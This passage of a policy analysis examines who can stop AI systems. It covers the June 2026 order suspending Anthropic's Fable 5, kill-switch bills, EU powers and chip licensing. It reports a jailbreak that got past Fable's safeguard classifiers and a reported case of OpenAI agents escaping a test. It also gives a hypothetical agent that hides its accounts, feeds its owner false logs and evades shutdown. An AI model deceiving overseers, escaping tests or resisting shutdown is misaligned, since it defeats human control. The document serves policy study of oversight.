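| Remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026 | Data centres check customers; chip suppliers check data centres | Suppliers, on some sales that need no licence; others disclose their plans when they apply for one | BIS can refuse a licence; the operator has to end the service |
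| Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House only) | Probably cloud providers, under later rules | Depends on later rules | BIS, through licences; the provider would carry out the cut-off |

The Cloud Security Act, a narrower bill that two House members introduced in June 2026, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help a provider that wants to report misuse but fears breaking its promises to customers, though a provider with a billion dollars invested in the customer could still decide not to report it.

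## What happens when a government agency holds the power to stop?

In June 2026 Amazon reported a danger in a new model from Anthropic, a cloud customer in which it had invested heavily. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and its chief executive told the US government. Within days the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The case tested a split arrangement in practice, because the government relied on one company to notice the danger and on another to end it.

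### Nine hours in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers wrote prompts that got past Fable's safeguards, a technique known as a jailbreak, and that the model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

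Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors. The Decoder reported that five other companies helped trigger the government's response.

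On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat, and Anthropic kept them running.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department ordered it to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. A report by Amazon had set off the stop, and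 Amazon also helped carry it out. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

About nine hours passed between the telephone call and the shutdown. According to The Decoder and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the 90-minute deadline applied to the written order, in which case Anthropic missed it by about three hours. Either way, the government acted faster than some critics of shutdown laws expect. Adam Thierer doubted that officials could use such a law immediately, but they issued an order three days after the model's release.

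Turning the models back on took much longer. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. An official told Axios that the heads of various agencies had gradually approved Anthropic's changes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). One department had ordered the stop, but several agencies had to agree to end it. That pattern is the better one when harm builds up quickly, according to the earlier arithmetic on two-person decisions. In this case it made customers who had done nothing wrong wait more than two weeks.

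### Was the alarm true?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the administration's version on X the day after the order. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware reported him as saying that the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos.

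Anthropic agreed that Amazon had found something but denied that it was dangerous. On the evening of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Over the next two weeks, the company repeated Amazon's work on other models. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

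Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder. She thought Amazon had described a technique used by people who defend systems.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic has published test results on that question and the administration has not, so the order looks like a spurious stop, or at least a much broader one than the danger required. But those results come from the company that wanted its product back. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, users have more of their harmless coding requests blocked.

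The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could learn the technique. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, and a government tester could check that score within days. The weakness is that the developers are writing the scale a government might use to decide whether to recall their products.

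### What the separate controller added

A separate controller can make up for its delay by catching false alarms, but only if it checks the alarms it receives. The Commerce Department had the means to check them, because it includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose researchers test AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

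When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined the case, the government had not published the order or its reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone asked CAISI about Amazon's finding before the order was issued. If nobody did, the split arrangement required another sign-off but did not lead to a second review of the finding.

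The government, as a separate controller, overcame Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic had declined to withdraw the models when officials asked, but it obeyed the legal order within hours, while saying publicly that the order was a mistake. If the danger had been as serious as Sacks claimed, the order would have kept Anthropic's refusal from blocking a necessary stop. Amazon could not have stopped access to Fable alone, because Anthropic also offered the model directly and through Google and Microsoft. Amazon could only have removed it from its own cloud, whereas the government's order closed all of these channels.

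However, the order was badly matched to the danger. If Fable helped people break into computers, an American criminal could have used it just as a foreign one could. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have obeyed the order and left the model running for every American. It would also have had to lock out its foreign employees, some of whom might have been the researchers needed to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic could not sort its users, so the stop was far broader than the text of the order.

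The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over the limits the company set on military use of its models, and the two sides were still in court. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Decoder reported that a source told Axios the escalation may have had less to do with the security risk than with the government's wider relationship with Anthropic.

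None of this proves retaliation. But the main reason for a separate controller is that it gains nothing from an unwarranted stop, and a government in a legal dispute with the developer cannot easily claim to have nothing to gain.

### An export law used as an off switch

No American law gave the government a general power to stop an AI model, so the Commerce Department used a law about exports. That law was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to both Rozenshtein and Just Security. Under it, the department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports as soon as the company receives the letter. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein believes June was the first time it used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

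How well export law fits depends on what the government was controlling. A model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run a copy, are the clearest example of technology that a company could export. But Fable's users never receive its weights, which stay on the servers. The department could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as those that help someone build hacking tools. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not keep such answers from users, which was in dispute. Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software, a gap that the Remote Access Security Act would close.

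Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, so it has not obtained a court ruling on these questions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a lawsuit would have had to rest on narrower grounds, such as a claim that the department had exceeded its powers. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may get a company faster and better results than litigation. That may be sound advice for one company, but it leaves the next one without a ruling to rely on. One customer did sue, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, which claimed that losing the models had seriously harmed its business.

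The agency began with only the power to stop, and in the negotiations it used that power to obtain powers to monitor. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for their tests.

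The order could also influence how other developers respond to government requests. On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary this is when the government can impose export controls on a model overnight. DW reported that later in June officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. Such a request may delay a model as effectively as an order, but it gives the company no decision to appeal.

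### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace this improvisation with a fixed procedure, at least for some emergencies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The date printed on the draft is 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public, so the incident better explains the attention the bill received than its design.

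The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules on what shutdown tools a covered company must have. The department would have to consider whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving users to an earlier version, and whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

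The developer would be the main monitor, through its 15-day incident reports, though the department could also demand documents and testimony. After receiving an order, the developer would have to carry it out, save the model's weights and records, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it had complied.

The bill begins to merge the roles of watching and stopping. The department that issued the order would also verify compliance, by inspection or by examining the company's data. It would rule on the company's request for reconsideration and could fine a company that disobeyed. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that. Information that a company submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

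This would still be faster than what happened in June. A company that used its full 48 hours to ask for reconsideration would get an answer, or an automatic refusal, within seven days of the order. Anthropic waited 18 days with no fixed timetable. If a mistaken shutdown cost the developer and its customers $5 million a day, 18 days would cost $90 million and seven days $35 million. But the saving depends on the department admitting within a week that it was wrong. If it let the five days run out, the company would have to continue in court.

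The fine for ignoring an order could reach $20 million a day. For a developer that barely qualified, earning $500 million a year from its system, the maximum fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue from that system. For a developer earning $50 billion a year from its models, or $137 million a day, it would be about 15% of that daily revenue. A very large company might find it cheaper to pay the fine while it contested the order, though the department could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

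### Incidents the bill might miss

The bill's definitions would exclude some of the cases that made people want it. People had learned to get Fable past its safeguards, but in June nobody claimed that it was out of control, and there was no report of damage near the $100 million threshold. Covered incidents also include an AI system hiding what it is doing or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, but neither obviously describes a model that answers a user's cleverly worded request. The department probably could not have used the Act against Fable, and the government would have used export controls again.

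The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government's lawyers could argue that breaking into another company was no longer part of the test, but the definition of a covered company would also be a problem for them. It refers to technology that a company offers to others and earns money from, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not sell. Read literally, an order might not cover that model. The Secretary could widen the definitions by rule, and would have to review them every year.

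Another limit is that the department could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". If a developer's own tests suggested that a model would try to escape next week, the department would have no emergency power to act before then. The sponsors may have wanted to prevent officials from acting on speculation. But officials have time to stop an undeclared training run like the film studio's before it does any harm.

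### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself or through independent experts. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine for failing to comply is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the maximum daily fine for ignoring an American order.

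The Commission has more ways to learn of a danger than Homeland Security would have. Developers of the models with the greatest risks must report serious incidents, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it suspects a specific risk. The panel is a second watcher in the sense used earlier, because it can raise an alarm without relying on the developer or the Commission. The Commission can also check whether a warning is justified before acting on it, a step that may have been missing in June.

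The procedure is slower because, except in urgent cases, a developer has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. A court challenge does not automatically suspend the measure. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the European market, so they are poorly suited to a prototype that a developer has never offered to anyone.

| | Who detects | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who confirms | Who hears appeals |
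|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Amazon's researchers and, reportedly, other companies | The White House and several departments; Commerce issued the order | Anthropic, with Amazon for its own cloud | No published check | Ordinary court review largely excluded; Anthropic negotiated |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee in late November 2026) | The developer, which must report | Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | The developer | The developer, then Homeland Security | Homeland Security, then a federal appeals court |
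| European Commission, since August 2026 | Developers, a scientific panel and the Commission's own tests | The Commission | The developer | The Commission | The EU courts |

In all three arrangements the government decides and the developer carries out the decision. In June that worked because Anthropic was willing to obey and ran Fable on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A government would need another way to stop a model if either condition failed.

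### Why a lawful power cut would be slow

In their white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues examined what American authorities could do then and arranged the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs. The last column of the table below applies the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered company to each rung.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail | Could an order under the Act reach them? |
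|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | A covered company must report incidents it knows of |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts that no human knows about | The developer; a cloud provider only if it sells the model too |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines it does not control | Yes |
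| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised | Not if it only runs the building |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough to keep it online | No |
| 6. Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computers in another country | No |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. It creates new accounts for itself and gives its owner false logs. The developer cannot stop it, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted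 agent or the machines.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security might have no one it could usefully order to act. The developer is probably large enough to be covered but could not comply. The company using the model could comply if it learned the truth, but it may earn far less than $500 million from the system and so not be covered. The data-centre operator could switch off the racks, but the Act would give the department no authority over the operator.

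If the private companies did not act voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts, according to Colgan and colleagues. Someone would first have to find the building that houses the computers. The government would then need a legal basis for an order against a landlord or utility that had done nothing wrong, and its existing powers over communications networks are either unsuited to this or untested. Cutting the power might not work either, since data centres in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. In the earlier model, a day's delay in stopping an agent that does $2 million of damage an hour costs $48 million, and disputes over jurisdiction could make the delay longer.

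Their complaint that current proposals neglect how to carry out a stop is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their own systems. But the complaint is right above the third rung. California's recommendations for emergency shutdowns have the same problem, since state officials also have no quick and lawful way to cut the power.

The white paper is also limited to American authority and to agents that cannot quickly move elsewhere. If an agent can copy itself to other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, better laws about electricity will not help much. The paper proposes no new procedure, but its ladder suggests one. A law could require data-centre operators and carriers to name a contact who answers at night, and let a court approve in advance the form of order they would receive.

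### Who should hold the power?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches when it is still dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The June order left each of those points open. Officials in several departments made the decision, the order covered more people than the danger did, and nobody published the standard that Fable had failed to meet.

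Rozenshtein wants Congress to supply the answers. He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off for national security reasons, it needs a legal framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, similarly argues for a stable system of regulation. He adds that foreign governments relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems lost it without warning. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, responded that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

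Anthropic did not object to the power itself. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that speed up AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model the tests found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases under a process set out in law.

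Amodei proposes a split arrangement in which the monitor has no power to stop computation and the controller does not choose its own evidence. This would have improved on what happened in June, when the evidence came from a company that both invested in the developer and supplied it, and reached the government by telephone. A tester with no stake in either company could have repeated Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 and reported the result to both sides. The proposal is less suited to stopping an agent that is already attacking someone, because a careful assessment takes days or weeks. It also depends on who appoints and pays the testers, which is a problem for Anthropic's own evaluators too.

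Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act put more weight on having a working shutdown mechanism than on who operates it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared the mechanism to the brakes on a car, which make it possible to drive fast. In a statement released by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he predicted that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers from those who cannot. That is a good argument for the technical part of the bill, but it gives no reason to put a government department in charge of the mechanism. If Beall is right, developers also have a commercial reason to build it themselves.

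Opponents of any such power fear what officials would do with it. Thierer called the June order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI and in central control over advanced computing. He also blamed Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, accused Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering". A 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner is titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

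The events of June support both the fear of political misuse and the worry that the government has a conflict of interest because it is also a large customer. On 5 June the administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security, which Hendrix discusses. It directs the security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A week later, the government itself stopped a system that its allies used. An agency with that policy would find it hard to judge a dangerous model that the military needed, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no separate procedure for such a case.

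The government would still have some power to stop AI systems even if the bill were rejected. It stopped Fable without a law written for the purpose, using a letter that the public has never seen. According to Just Security's analysis, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue more private orders of this kind. People who distrust officials with this power therefore have a reason to want a law that limits it. Such a law could make an emergency order expire after 72 hours unless the government published its evidence and someone outside the issuing department approved an extension. The law would also have to prevent officials from using export controls to avoid these limits.

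## Can a chip report on itself without being open to remote shutdown?

If smugglers have moved chips to an unknown building in another country, officials may have nobody to send a shutdown order to. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to make chips that report their location, stop working unless they have permission to run, or both. Reporting a location does not stop a chip from running, but the chip's owner has to trust that nobody will later turn the reporting system into an off switch. American and Chinese officials, Nvidia and members of Congress have argued about this since 2025.

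### Timing a signed reply

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method of verifying a chip's location, using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a private key stored inside it, which proves that no other machine answered. If each message contains a new random number, a smuggler cannot record a reply and play it back later.

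No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 3,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in fibre-optic cable, so the limit for a signal sent through fibre is about 1,000 km. Any time lost to processing or indirect cable routes means the chip is even closer.

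Suppose the server is in Singapore and somebody has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light, the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds, and no software could reduce that to 10. A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds could be up to 6,000 km away or nearby on a congested network. The server's operator would therefore repeat the check and keep the fastest result. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which side of the border the chip was on.

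GPS would be more precise, but its signals do not get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake. The timing check reveals only the chip's rough location and nothing about the data on it, so it could not have shown whether the film studio was rendering video.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compared this method with others, including inventory software, video inspections and chips sent in by post. It recommended timing checks backed by physical inspections, at a cost it called feasible but "non-trivial", and warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention. The checks only produce leads, so when a chip stops replying, an inspector still has to find out whether someone stole it or unplugged a cable. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS, the US export-control agency, to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That third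 party would monitor the chips but have no control over them, since a chip that gave the wrong answer, or none, would keep running.

### A permission that expires

In a location check, the chip provides a signature and an outside party verifies it. An operating licence reverses these roles, and the chip stops working if the outside party's signature is missing or out of date.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed such licences for AI chips in data centres. A security module, a protected part of the chip, would check that the chip's firmware (its built-in software) was valid and up to date. Where the rules required it, the module would also check that the chip had its own current licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from running. The manufacturer or a regulator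 would renew the licence periodically.

Some companies already sell other hardware with licences like this. Aarne, Fist and Withers thought AI chips had some of the necessary technology, but engineers would have to strengthen it against owners determined to break it. They estimated that this would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check across the whole chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each guard an essential operation, such as routing data. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, which keeps its operation off. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip's owner sends it to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the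 circuit and raises the allowance if the signature is genuine. Each operation then uses up one unit, and the block disables the operation again when the allowance reaches zero.

A block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie relies on expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

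| | Location check | Operating licence | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored on the chip | A private key for signing replies | A public key for checking licences | A public key and an allowance in each block |
| Who signs what | The chip signs its reply | The manufacturer or a regulator signs a licence for the chip | An authoriser signs a licence for each block's nonce |
| If nothing valid arrives | Officials have a lead to investigate | The chip stops when the licence expires | The block stops when its allowance runs out |
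| Who could stop the chip | Nobody | Whoever holds the signing key | Whoever holds the signing key, perhaps a regulator or a group of states |
| Progress | Nvidia has demonstrated a software version | In use on other hardware; proposed for AI chips | A design on paper |

Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version. It would be the quickest to introduce because it would use security hardware that chips already have, but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat.

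### When silence becomes a stop

The authoriser needs grounds for renewing or refusing a licence, and Petrie leaves others to decide what those should be. A valid request shows that a genuine chip needs a licence, but not where the chip is. A smuggler in Shenzhen could email the nonces to a front company in Malaysia, which would pass them to the authoriser and send back the licences. To prevent this, the authoriser could require a location check before each renewal. CNAS similarly suggests using licences to deal with a chip's user who refuses to take part in a legally required check.

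With this condition, a chip that fails to report eventually stops without any order from the monitor. The company running the landmark servers could shut down a customer's cluster by recording its replies as late, and a fault in the company's equipment would have the same effect. Without the condition, a false reading would only send an inspector on a wasted trip.

Giving the signing key to a separate office does not solve this if the office renews every licence that comes with a good report and no others, because whoever writes the reports is then the controller in practice. The office could instead renew licences by default and refuse only chips that it had itself blacklisted after looking at the evidence. A missing report would then start an inquiry. However, a smuggled chip could obtain another licence during the inquiry. If the inquiry took 20 days and each licence lasted 30, the chip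 could run for up to 50 days instead of 30.

### How long should a licence last?

Suppose a regulator issues 30-day licences and renews them only after a satisfactory location report. A smuggler who diverts a chip just after a renewal can use it for at most 30 days, minus the time it spends in transit. If the regulator renews each licence only on the day it expires and the smuggler takes the chip on a random day, the licence has 15 days left on average.

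In 30 days, the film studio's 8,000 chips would reach 83% of the European threshold of 10^25 operations, so the licences would expire shortly before the chips crossed it. An AI agent doing $2 million of damage an hour would do $1.4 billion in the same period. Expiry can therefore control slow harms, but somebody still has to switch off the chips in an emergency.

In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that smugglers had unplugged and shipped would arrive unable to work. The 30 days would matter mainly for chips that stay in place and keep running, for example after a banned company has secretly taken over the data centre.

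Honest users depend on the licence server to keep their chips running. Suppose it serves a million chips with 30-day licences that expire on evenly spread dates, and each chip renews only on the last day. If the server fails, about 33,000 chips stop on the first day and another 33,000 each day after that. In a three-day outage, users would lose about 150,000 chip-days, worth $7.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

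Early renewal avoids this. If every chip renews its 30-day licence weekly, it always has at least 23 days left, so a three-day outage stops nobody. In general, a diverted chip can run for the full length of the licence, and honest users are safe from outages shorter than that length minus the time between renewals.

| Licence lasts | Renewed every | Longest run of a diverted chip | Outage that honest users can survive |
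|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | None |
| 30 days | 7 days | 30 days | 23 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |

Early renewal also helps the smuggler, because a chip taken on a random day has an average of 26.5 days left on its licence instead of 15. Shorter licences limit the smuggler but put honest users at greater risk. With 24-hour licences, the three-day outage would stop all one million chips for about two days and cost nearly $100 million.

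Whatever dates engineers choose, a failed server and an unplugged cable have the same effect on the chip, because no licence arrives in either case. If engineers let chips keep working without a licence, smugglers will unplug the cable, but if they don't, a long outage will stop chips without anyone having decided to stop them.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communication, and emergency routes such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. The keys need backups in several places, because destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. The reset to zero also causes trouble for honest users, because a data centre that restarts after a power cut needs new licences immediately. If the licence server is down too, the chips will not work, however recently their licences were renewed.

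### The argument over backdoors

American proposals originally combined tracking with locking. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, told Reuters he was planning a bill to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, deals only with tracking. Eight House members introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

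Chinese officials suspected that Nvidia had already put a backdoor, a hidden way into a device, in its H20 chip. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, demanded documents about it. Nvidia had made the H20 for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that any backdoor existed. He cited as a warning the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s to which officials would have had a spare key.

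Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, says the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It notes that the chips are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It objects to controls that can disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. A published operating licence would not be a backdoor in that sense, because buyers would know about it. But it would still let somebody else stop the chip, so knowing about it would hardly make a Chinese buyer feel safer.

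The suspicion of secret tracking may have had some basis. *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*, from heise online, repeats a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers. This is evidence of secret monitoring, but not of a shutdown switch inside the chips.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

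In December 2025 Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their own servers. It collects data on power use, temperature, chip activity, software versions and location, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The software cannot disable a chip or change what the chip does. Its code is open, so customers can inspect it.

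According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program only reads data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official as saying that the location feature would rely on communication delays with the company's servers. This is the timing method described above.

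Jacobs pointed out that an optional tool would do little against smuggling, since smugglers could decline to install it. Within a year, Nvidia was making the tool compulsory for some customers. By early November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

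On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas specialist AI cloud providers to use the tool. They would use it to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they had and where, and Nvidia would also visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the company had disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

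The requirement gives Nvidia a larger role in monitoring chips it has already sold, but its main means of control is still to refuse further sales, as it did with Megaspeed. Nvidia also has reasons to overlook what it finds, because reporting a diverted shipment would lose it a customer and embarrass it. CSET's independent server operator would have less to lose by reporting one.

### What the Chip Security Act would do

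The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement for exported AI chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted a chip. Software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits would all count, so the department could carry out the law without making any chip report on itself. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a dishonest operator could move the evidence before the auditors arrived.

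In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae, Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him, though never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. If the final text keeps the one-year limit, the department's deadline would be about the end of 2027.

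Officials could use the Act to find a diverted chip but not to disable it. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing disables a device outside a permitted area). Under that wording, the Commerce Department could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one, and Congress could require one in another law. The group therefore overstates the clause when it claims that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

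Foster plans to propose such a law in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require licences for operating advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* also describes a chip that needs a valid licence to run. Neither account specifies who would sign the licences or how long they would last, so it is not yet clear how the bill would affect honest users during an outage.

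### Is reporting alone safe to accept?

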